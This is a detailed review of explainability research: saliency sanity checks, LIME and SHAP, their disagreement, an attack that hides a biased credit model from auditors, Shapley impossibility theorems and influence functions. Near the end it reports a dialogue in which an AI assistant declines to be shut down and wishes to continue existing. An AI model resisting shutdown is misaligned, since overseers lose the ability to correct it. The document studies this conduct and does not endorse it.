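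This evidence consists of example maps rather than scores over many images, but it is enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. The practical warning still holds for ordinary photographs, where a person looking at the outline of a single bird cannot tell whether training affected it. Yona and Greenfeld also concluded that the test is too weak to choose between the two methods, since both pass once researchers control for the task.

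Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to the scoring. One common measure of similarity between two maps A and B, the structural similarity index, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. If both maps are random dots, the covariance is near zero and so is the score, which the test counts as an excellent result. A method that ignored the network and printed noise would come out near the top. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so the plain gradient may owe part of its success to this.

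They also argued that randomising layers from the top down should not change a faithful map completely. If the untouched lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can, whether trained or random. Strong activations also tend to dominate the layers above them. Suppose two groups have the same number of activations, but those in one are at least ten times as large as those in the other. With random weights, the weaker group has at most about a 3 per cent chance of outweighing the stronger one when the stronger one's contribution is positive. In networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, randomising that layer can leave the output scores largely intact, so the map should stay largely intact too.

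These arguments explain why maps change slowly in the early steps of the procedure. They explain less well why Guided Backpropagation's maps had hardly changed even at the last step, when no trained layer remained.

Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backpropagation did well on a different test of faithfulness. They replaced the 30 regions that each map ranked highest with blurred copies and measured how far the network's score fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which several members of the team had helped to invent, clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. The blurred images are unnatural, and covering the regions in a different way can rank the methods differently, as the team acknowledged. A possible explanation for both results is that the network does rely on the object in photographs of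 single objects, so a map that traces outlines can rank the regions well without depending much on the weights.

The team advised using randomisation only to check whether it changes a map at all, and never to rank the methods that pass. They proposed refinements, such as measuring change only at pixels the lower layers respond to, but conceded that each would need adapting to particular architectures. The original procedure has remained in use. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both controls to networks that locate objects, and *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, repeats the 2018 conclusion about Guided Backpropagation.

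Some later papers conclude too much from a pass. *SUNY* (2023), which introduces a saliency method, presents the test as a way to establish that an explanation is reliable. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a vision transformer, a newer type of image model, and takes the low similarity after randomisation to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". Random noise would also produce low similarity, so the test can expose a method that ignores the network but cannot show that a method describes the network correctly.

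### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

Engineers want explanations largely to catch models that are right for the wrong reason. One network trained to detect hip fractures, for example, relied on which scanner had taken the image. To test whether saliency maps help catch such models, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted misleading cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). They tied one category to a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a model had learned the cue, they added it to images the model had placed in other categories. They called a model spurious if more than 85 per cent of these images switched to the linked category, and normal if, for every cue, fewer than 10 per cent did.

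Researchers who knew about the tag and looked at images containing it could see that the maps highlighted it. They scored each map's similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. On the hand X-rays, three methods, including the plain gradient, scored 0.65 to 0.67, and Guided Backpropagation scored 0.81. But the maps of normal models, which ignored the tag, also resembled the ideal map, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61, and up to 0.81 on the dog photographs. Guided Backpropagation had the highest score in both comparisons, as expected of a method that marks anything with sharp edges. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

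Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. Participants saw either the predictions alone or the predictions with one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image; TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names; or the training images that most influenced the prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

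| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Among participants who were not warned, those who saw any of the explanations rated the spurious model one point lower than those who saw none. The drop was statistically significant, so the explanations helped somewhat, but the median rating was 3, the middle of the scale, and these participants did not reject the model. Among those who were warned, only the TCAV group rejected it, and TCAV works only if somebody has thought of the right concept to test. The one-point differences also warrant caution, because warned participants who saw no explanation rated the spurious model above the normal one.

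*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues, using a measure designed to compare all types of explainer, that some may detect unknown cues. Such a measure can show that an explanation contains a trace of the cue, but the ratings address more directly whether a person who suspects nothing would notice that trace. In a similar 2021 experiment on text classifiers, Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues found that the success of these methods depended on the task, the planted shortcut and the dataset.

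### What the correction left standing

The 2013 formula still measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel at one exact input. The tests discredited the stronger claim that a map that looks right shows why the network decided as it did. They did more damage to Guided Backpropagation, because its output on ordinary photographs can look the same whether or not the network has been trained. Adebayo and colleagues still recommend gradient maps for confirming that a model relies on a visible cue the engineer already suspects.

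Even for that narrower task, engineers have a strong alternative to saliency maps. An engineer who suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag can paste the tag onto other X-rays and count how many diagnoses change, which is how the researchers established that their own models were spurious. This test measures the model's reliance on the tag directly, whereas participants who had been warned and given SmoothGrad maps still gave the spurious model a middling rating. A map may help the engineer decide what to paste, which is close to the role in triage and debugging that Barez and colleagues allowed input attribution in 2026. The correction narrowed the use of saliency maps without ending it, but the maps have not yet passed a fair test against the simpler method on the narrower task.

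## Whether post-hoc explainers agree and can be manipulated

LIME and SHAP, two popular post-hoc explainers, need only a model's inputs and outputs, so they work on any kind of model. A regulator auditing a bank's credit model, for example, can often only submit applicants' records and read the scores, without access to the gradients needed to draw a saliency map. Engineers have applied LIME and SHAP in medicine, finance and law, often to check a model for bias. Researchers later tested whether different explainers agree about a decision, whether a dishonest developer can control the explanation, and what a user can conclude from it.

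### How LIME and SHAP divide the credit

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. To explain one decision, LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum of the features to the results. It looks for the weighted sum g that minimises

Σ π(x′) · [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the model, x′ runs over the altered copies, π(x′) gives closer copies more influence, and Ω(g) penalises a sum that uses many features. The weights in g are the explanation.

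The user has to choose how far the copies can differ from the original input. Suppose a model approves every applicant with an income above 50,000 and refuses everyone else. For an applicant with an income of 40,000, the model refuses every copy whose income is within 5,000 of that, so income gets a weight of zero. If the copies' incomes vary by up to 20,000 either way, the model approves some of them and income gets a positive weight. Both weights are accurate for the range of incomes they cover.

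SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, replaces LIME's hand-picked settings with a rule from cooperative game theory. The Shapley value divides a team's earnings among its members. Imagine that the members join one at a time, and record how much the earnings rise when member i joins. The Shapley value of i is the average of that rise over every possible order of joining:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

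The sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, n is the number of members, and v(S) is what S earns alone. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) lists the axioms that only this division satisfies. Members who always contribute equally get equal shares, a member who never contributes gets nothing, and when two games are combined, each member's share is the sum of their shares in the separate games.

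In SHAP, the features are the members, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The credits therefore add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction. This guarantee gives SHAP a mathematical justification that LIME lacks, but it depends on how the user defines v.

### How the fill-in rule decides the answer

A model cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other records. It can draw these values without regard to the known features (the independent rule) or draw only values that occur alongside them (the conditional rule). For example, a model might output x₁ and ignore x₂, in data where the two are always equal and each is 0 or 1 with equal chance. In the case to explain, both are 1.

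| Known features | v, independent rule | v, conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only when x₂ alone is known. Under the independent rule, x₁ is still a coin toss, but under the conditional rule, x₂ = 1 implies that x₁ = 1. The features can join in two orders, and each feature's credit is the average of what it adds in each. Under the independent rule, x₁ adds 0.5 in either order and x₂ adds nothing, so their credits are 0.5 and 0. Under the conditional rule, whichever feature joins first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25. The credits differ even though both calculations use the same model, data and formula.

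Suppose x₁ is an applicant's neighbourhood and x₂ is race. An engineer who wants to know which column the model uses needs the independent rule, which correctly gives race no credit. An auditor looking for redlining, where a lender uses neighbourhood as a stand-in for race, would learn more from the conditional rule. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice depends on the application.

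Researchers disagree about whether Shapley values should use the independent or the conditional rule. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued on causal grounds for the independent rule. SHAP's theoretical justification used the conditional rule, but parts of the software computed the independent version as an approximation. Janzing and his colleagues considered the approximation correct and attempts to improve on it mistaken. Aas, Jullum and Løland argued for the conditional rule in risk management, because the independent rule tests the model on combinations of feature values that never occur. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, the choice is often the most consequential one a user of Shapley values makes.

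Another problem with the conditional rule is that its credits depend on which columns the user counts as features. Suppose a model approves a loan only if the applicant has both a job and a bank account. Half the population has a job, half has a bank account, and the two are independent. For an applicant with both, the credits are 0.375 each. If a second column duplicates the bank account, the job's credit rises to 0.417, and the two bank-account columns get 0.167 each, or 0.333 together. Kumar and colleagues derived the general form of this result and pointed out that if one column is a protected characteristic and its duplicate is not, two fairness audits of the same model could produce different numbers.

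The independent rule avoids this but has a worse weakness. A model that outputs x₂ instead of x₁ gives the same answer on every record that can occur, yet the independent rule swaps the credit assigned to the two features. The explanation therefore depends on the model's output on records that cannot occur, and a developer can exploit that.

### Hiding a biased classifier

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, imagined a company that wants to deploy a discriminatory model f and has to let regulators query it. The company adds a harmless model ψ and a detector that recognises artificial records:

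e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) otherwise

The model uses f to make decisions about real people. LIME and SHAP query it mostly with artificial records, which it answers using ψ, so their explanations describe ψ. To build the detector that tells the two kinds of record apart, the researchers altered real records as each explainer would, labelled the real and altered ones, and trained a random forest of 100 decision trees to separate them.

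They tested the attack on records of 6,172 defendants from a Florida county (the COMPAS data), 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. In each case f used a single sensitive feature. For COMPAS, it labelled all African-American defendants high risk, and no one else. It used the white share of the population for the communities and gender for the loan applicants. The harmless model relied on one or two invented features unrelated to race or, for the German data, on loan payments as a share of income. The table gives the percentage of test records on which the attack displaced the sensitive feature from the top of the explanation.

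| Data | LIME, one harmless feature | SHAP, one harmless feature | SHAP, two harmless features |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100 | 84 | 67 |
| Communities | 100 | 100 | 71 |
| German credit | 91 | 85 | not tested |

SHAP was harder to fool than LIME, partly because its credits must add up to a fixed total, which tends to spread them over several features. The classifiers built to fool LIME reproduced the biased decisions on every real test record, but those built to fool SHAP did so on only 75 to 91 per cent, because the detector misclassified some real records as artificial.

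Changing the explainer's settings did not help the regulator. The attack on LIME worked equally well over a wide range of neighbourhood sizes, and the attack on SHAP still worked when the set of background records changed. Running both explainers gave some protection, because classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, though some built to fool SHAP also fooled LIME.

The researchers also measured how good the detector had to be for the attack to work. On a scale where 1 is perfect, LIME began to miss the bias once the detector scored about 0.8. SHAP's explanations started to shift at about 0.45, but hiding the bias completely took a very accurate detector. A defence should therefore make the explainer's queries hard to tell from real records. The conditional rule does this in principle, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a variant that measures the same thing as the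 independent rule but uses only realistic combinations of features. Both require a model of how the features vary together, and an exact conditional calculation for 20 features would need more than a million distributions. *SHLIME* (2025) targets this attack and uses the COMPAS experiments as its reference point.

An auditor who has real records can also compare decisions across groups. Counting high-risk labels by race would have exposed the COMPAS classifier immediately, whatever its explanations showed. The attack is most dangerous where the auditor relies on the explainer alone, or where the bias is too subtle to show up in a simple count.

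### Disagreement without an adversary

Explainers can conflict even when developers use them honestly. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often found conflicting results. Nearly all thought the raw scores from different methods were not comparable. They instead compared the top features, their order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome.

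The researchers turned these habits into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that hold the same position in both lists, sign agreement counts only those with the same direction, and signed rank agreement counts only those that match on both. Rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement compare how the two explanations order any set of features the user cares about.

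They applied the measures to LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods. For the COMPAS and German credit data, the models were logistic regression, a neural network and two kinds of tree ensemble. The other models were a text classifier for news articles and an image classifier. The gradient-based methods do not work on tree ensembles. For the neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders on multiple records. On news articles, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images divided into large regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient-based methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

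Some of the higher scores are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. The COMPAS data had seven features, and the researchers compared the top five. Two random lists of five would share about 3.6 features on average, so chance alone gives a feature agreement of about 0.71.

Some of the disagreement, however, involves no error, because some methods measure slopes and others measure contributions. In a model that multiplies income by a weight β, the gradient is β, while SHAP's credit is β times the difference between the person's income and the average. Someone with an average income therefore gets a SHAP credit of zero, however large β is. The results on the tabular data fit this distinction. The plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input consistently agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different groups consistently disagreed. Conflict between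 explainers is therefore weaker evidence against any one of them than a failed randomisation test, but it is a serious problem for a user who reads every score as "importance".

Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose SHAP in about two-thirds of the conflicts that involved it, and gradient × input in only 7 per cent of those involving it. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published. Another third were that the explanation matched the participant's intuition, which tests whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the network.

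Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts between explanations in their own work. Seven settled them with personal rules, such as choosing a favourite method, five described no way of settling them, and two measured how well each explanation matched the model. The study's headline figure, that 86 per cent had no principled approach, therefore refers to 12 of 14 people.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explainers agree about them. Users would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but explainers that agree can still be wrong.

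### Why credit is a poor guide to action

Kumar and colleagues objected to Shapley values even when no one manipulates the explanation and the features are independent. Suppose a model multiplies two features that both average zero, and one person's values are 10 and 0.1. The output is 1. With either feature missing, the expected output is zero, so neither contributes anything alone. SHAP therefore gives each 0.5, even though adding 0.1 to the second feature would double the output and adding 0.1 to the first would raise it by 1 per cent.

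Kumar and colleagues gave another example with a single feature x, which has mean 0 and variance 1, and the model 2 − (x − 1)². At x = 1 the score is 2 and the average score is 0, so SHAP gives x a credit of 2. Someone who wants a higher score might conclude that x should go up, but the score already peaks at x = 1, so any change lowers it. SHAP explains why a score differs from the average, but people usually want to know what would change it. Kumar and colleagues advised against Shapley values except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

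*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that even exactly computed Shapley values can be zero for a feature that matters to a prediction and non-zero for one that does not. In that paper, a feature matters if it appears in at least one rule that guarantees the prediction and contains no unnecessary conditions.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) gives a general proof that addresses the objection that trained models rarely resemble such hand-picked functions. The proof covers every method that is both complete and linear. A complete method gives credits that add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline, which can be one record or a set of records. When a model is a sum of functions of one feature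 each, a linear method gives each feature the credit it would get if its function were the whole model.

SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients. That method starts from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. For each feature it averages the slope along the way and multiplies by the distance travelled:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

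The theorem also requires the baseline to include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, which it almost always does. The family of possible models must also be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near x with simple, piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this condition.

A user might look at the credit assigned to a feature to judge whether raising that feature slightly will raise or lower the score. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no rule based only on the credit is guaranteed to do better at this than a coin toss. A rule's sensitivity is the rate at which it correctly identifies one case, and its specificity is the rate for the other. A coin toss scores 0.5 on each, and the guaranteed sensitivity and specificity of any rule based only on the credit add up to at most 1.

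A feature's credit can have the opposite sign from its local effect, even in a model with one feature. A loan model that uses only income might give an applicant a score of 0.6 and slightly richer applicants slightly more. Completeness fixes income's credit at 0.6 minus the average score, so if the average is 0.4, the credit is +0.2. If the model's scores then change only for people with very different incomes, and the average rises to 0.8, the credit becomes −0.2, although nothing has changed near the applicant. Likewise, income can have a credit of +0.2 in a model whose score falls with income near the applicant.

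The theorem rules out two common inferences: that a positive credit means raising the feature will raise the output, and that a zero credit means the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that some eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The criteria may have had no effect, but the Shapley values could not establish that.

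A guarantee has to hold for every model in the family, but training might produce only well-behaved ones. To check, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded the model's output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every comparison. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images every method was near chance, though each feature was a single pixel, and few users would ask about one pixel.

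The proof does not cover LIME or plain gradients, which are not both complete and linear. Gradients reliably show how a model responds to small enough changes, and all the methods recover linear models exactly. SHAP's literal claim, that its credits divide up the gap between a prediction and the average prediction, also still holds under the theorem.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. To learn whether a higher income would help an applicant, a bank can raise the income in the record and rerun the model. Checking many features jointly takes more runs, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten pixels, and models whose output cannot change faster than their input, about 20,000 runs detect over 90 per cent of the models that respond to a small change, with no false alarms.

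### Debugging and current practice

Defenders of these tools mostly make a modest claim for them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks. If SHAP gives a large credit to the patient's record number in a diagnostic model, an engineer can remove that column, retrain, and see whether accuracy on patients from another hospital improves. If the lead was wrong, the engineer has wasted only a few hours. This defence covers only the suspicious features that an explainer highlights. When an explainer wrongly gives a feature little or no credit, an engineer who trusts that result will not run the test that would show the mistake.

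Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had experience with explainability methods. About 71 per cent had used feature attribution, which includes LIME and SHAP, and 53 per cent had aimed to debug a model. About 44 per cent said the explanations had helped significantly, and 32 per cent said moderately. But 44 per cent did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and 24 per cent had either not tested faithfulness or had assumed it. Respondents chose methods for ease of use (53 per cent) and popularity (47 per cent) more often than for the rigour of the research behind them (29 per cent). Satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and an earlier study found that data scientists could be enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

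The team also used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By that count, 77 per cent proposed a new method, 11 per cent formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and 11 per cent included a user study. The figures are approximate, since the model's answers matched the researchers' in 88 per cent of a sample of only 25.

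Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the field should prioritize definitions, required properties, evaluation and practical use over further ad-hoc methods. They ask that every paper state a precise goal and make claims that experiments could refute. They do not call for a halt to new methods, and they exempt research on model internals that mainly aims at scientific understanding. Moshkovitz's co-authors include Himabindu Lakkaraju, who worked on both the attack and the disagreement study, and Rudin, who would rather engineers built readable models where they can.

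They consider the objection that deep learning itself advanced through ad-hoc methods long before theory caught up. They answer that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because its predictions measurably improved, and that explainability has none. Experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that LIME and SHAP could be tested on tasks such as advising a loan applicant, where rerunning the model shows whether the explanation was right.

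## How influence functions were discredited and revived

Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP explain a decision by scoring parts of the input. Sometimes it is more useful to know which training examples led to the decision. If a hospital's model makes the same mistake for most children, the cause may be a few odd patient records. An engineer could check by leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting one record, training the model again and comparing the two predictions. Checking 20,000 records takes 20,000 training runs. Influence functions estimate the outcome without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for small datasets, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them to deep learning.

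### The formula, and a case small enough to check

Training adjusts a network's weights θ to make the average loss, a measure of error, as small as possible over n examples. Koh and Liang asked how the best weights would move if one example z counted for slightly more or less. Their formula for the influence of z on the loss at a test example is

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Deleting z lowers its weight by 1/n, so the predicted change in the test loss is −I/n.

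The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The training gradient, ∇L(z), lists the slope of z's loss with respect to each weight and shows which way z pushes the weights. The Hessian, H, is a table with a row and a column for every weight, showing how quickly each slope changes as each weight moves. If the average loss is a valley with the trained model at the bottom, the Hessian describes how steeply the sides rise. Its inverse converts a push into a distance, because the same push moves the weights further where the sides are gentle than where they are steep. The test gradient, ∇L(z_test), then converts that movement into a change in the test loss.

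The mean of a few numbers is a model with a single weight, so anyone can check the influence-function estimate by hand. Suppose the data are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the loss for each number x is ½(θ − x)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, 4, where the slope of the loss for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. Each number's loss has a curvature of 1, so the Hessian, which is their average, is also 1. The estimated shift from deleting the 10 is therefore −6/(5 × 1) = −1.2. The mean of the remaining numbers is 2.5, so the true shift is −1.5.

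The estimate falls short because it uses the curvature from before the 10 was deleted. Each of the five numbers contributes a fifth of the curvature, so deleting one leaves 0.8 of it, and dividing −1.2 by 0.8 gives the correct change, −1.5. Koh and Liang's derivation includes a term for the deleted example's curvature but drops it because it is negligible when the change in weight is tiny. For a mean of 55,000 numbers, the resulting error would be one part in 55,000.

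In a deep network the error can be much larger. One unusual example may supply most of the curvature along some combination of weights. If it supplies nine tenths, then by the same arithmetic the true shift is ten times the estimate. A network's curvature can also change as the weights move, unlike that of a squared error, which is the same everywhere. Some directions may be flat, in which case the Hessian has no inverse. The loss can also have many low points, and a retrained network may settle in a different one.

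Koh and Liang knew that deep networks broke their assumptions and tested their method on one anyway, a handwritten-digit classifier with 2,616 weights that had not finished converging. They added a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal, a fix called damping, which makes the matrix behave as it would at a minimum of the loss. For the 100 most influential training images, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

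Their applications were more striking, but both used logistic regression, whose loss has a single minimum. In the first, they trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital, after removing children's records until only four remained, three of them from children who had been readmitted. The model made errors on many other children, and for one of these errors, those four records had influence scores 30 to 40 times as high as the next. In the second, they flipped a tenth of a spam filter's training labels. Checking the most influential emails first repaired the data faster than checking those with the highest loss. The evidence that the method worked on a deep network came from the digit reader with 2,616 weights.

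### When retraining disagreed

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested networks of up to 50 layers. For each network they chose a test image, found the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on it, and retrained after deleting each one. To save time, they started from the trained weights and ran 6 per cent of the original steps. They also compared networks trained with and without weight decay, a penalty on large weights that makes the loss more like a simple valley. The table gives the correlation between estimated and actual changes in loss on the highest-loss test image, for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

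| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (2,600 weights) | 0.95 | 0.41 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet (44,000 weights) | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| ResNet18 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| ResNet50 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

The estimates for the digits were good only in the two smallest networks. They worsened less sharply on the photographs, where the estimates for two of the larger networks were better without weight decay. Accuracy also depended on the test image. For LeNet on the digits, the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.28 when the test image had a middling loss.

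Errors in approximating the inverse Hessian could not explain all of this. On a dataset of 150 iris flowers, Basu and colleagues used a network small enough that they could compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the examples, was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it.

They then tried ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, and got correlations below 0.15 for both test images. But the benchmark itself was suspect. Training the original model for two more passes over the full training set lowered the loss on one test image by 0.679, and a change that large can easily hide the effect of deleting a single image.

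Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) investigated the doubts about the benchmark in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*. They repeated the iris experiment 50 times from different random starting weights and found no significant effect of the network's width or depth, although the 2020 study had reported that both made the estimates worse. On the digits, they saw sharp jumps in the test loss during retraining, which suggested that the network was leaving its original loss minimum. They concluded that the apparent fragility came from flawed tests, which were not evidence that the explanations were wrong. But those tests could not show that the estimates were right either, and in their own experiments accuracy still fell sharply as the networks grew.

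### A different target

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, had by then split the mismatch between influence functions and retraining into five parts:

- Warm-start gap: the formula describes the surroundings of the trained weights, while a network retrained from scratch can end up somewhere else.
- Proximity gap: damping works like a penalty for moving away from the trained weights, and ordinary retraining has no such penalty.
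- Non-convergence gap: engineers usually stop training early, so further training changes the network even if no example is missing.
- Linearisation error: the formula extends a straight line from the current weights, as in the case of the mean.
- Solver error: computers can only approximate the inverse Hessian of a large network.

For the mean, linearisation accounts for the whole error of 0.3. In the neural networks, by contrast, most of the error came from the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps, and for most networks the linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller.

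Bae and colleagues regarded the three large gaps as differences between two questions rather than as mistakes, and wrote down the question that the formula comes close to answering. They called its exact answer the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. If θₛ stands for the trained weights, the PBRF is the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(θ, θₛ) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

The first term penalises any change in the model's outputs on the training examples. For a squared error, Dᵢ is half the squared difference between the new and old predictions for example i. The second term rewards a higher loss on z, with ε = 1/n for a deletion. The third term keeps the weights close to their old values, and λ is the amount of damping. The resulting model has partly unlearned z but otherwise behaves as before.

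To compare the two targets, they deleted random digits from the training set and measured how well influence estimates matched the change in test loss after retraining from scratch, after retraining from the trained weights, and under the PBRF.

| Network | From scratch | From trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
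| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

These figures show even worse agreement with retraining than those from 2020, at least partly because the researchers deleted random examples instead of the most influential ones. The close match with the PBRF is less impressive than it looks, because the PBRF is defined with the same damping and fixed starting point that the formula assumes. Still, the match was close despite linearisation and solver errors, which could have spoiled it.

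Whether estimating the PBRF is useful depends on the task. Bae and colleagues argued that tasks such as finding mislabelled examples do not need an exact prediction of retraining. For an unfinished model, they thought the PBRF might be preferable, since it leaves out the effects of extra training that had confounded the ImageNet test. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) supports the view that the estimates hold only locally. The researchers fixed every source of randomness and retrained on a slightly altered loss. The weights still diverged exponentially from the originals, and the influence scores predicted the changes in loss less and less well as retraining went on.

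### Scaling up to language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied the revised method to four language models at Anthropic, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion weights. The largest model in earlier work had 300 million.

The main obstacle was the size of the Hessian. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its curvature table has a trillion entries. The team used EK-FAC, an approximation that treats layers separately and builds each layer's table from two much smaller ones. One records how the layer's incoming activations vary together, and the other does the same for the slopes at its outputs. A final step corrects the scale of the result. For the example layer, EK-FAC stores about three million numbers.

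The team compared the estimates with the PBRF because retraining would have taken too much compute. On small networks and on the 810-million-weight model, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the standard iterative method, LiSSA, and far faster. Both were more accurate than a baseline that ignores the Hessian and takes the dot product of the two gradients.

The researchers then looked for the training texts that most influenced particular outputs. In one dialogue, an AI assistant declines to be shut down and says it would like to continue existing. For the smallest model, the most influential texts only shared phrases with the dialogue, such as "continue existing" in an article about Israeli politics. For the largest, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's crew parts from its computer, Hal, and another was about a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and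 colleagues found the same shift from shared words to shared themes in programming, mathematics and text in other languages.

No single text explained an output, because influence was spread over a very large number of them. In the 22-billion-weight model, the top 1 per cent of texts accounted for 12 to 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the output. A text had almost no influence unless its phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. For example, a text that named George Washington before mentioning the first President would do little to help a model complete "The first President of the United States was".

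Grosse and colleagues also concluded that role-playing, as in the shutdown dialogue, came from imitating similar passages, not sophisticated planning. The method gives weak support for this, because they expected it to miss changes such as the formation of complex circuits during training. They also searched only a fraction of the training text, and their models were smaller than the assistant that produced the dialogue.

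Some high-scoring texts owed their scores to just a few tokens and often looked irrelevant. The researchers marked these as spurious and normally showed the top text that remained. They acknowledged that they did not know whether the excluded texts reflected errors or real influence. Filtering out results that look irrelevant makes the remaining ones look more plausible, whether or not they better reflect real influence.

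### A simple baseline wins

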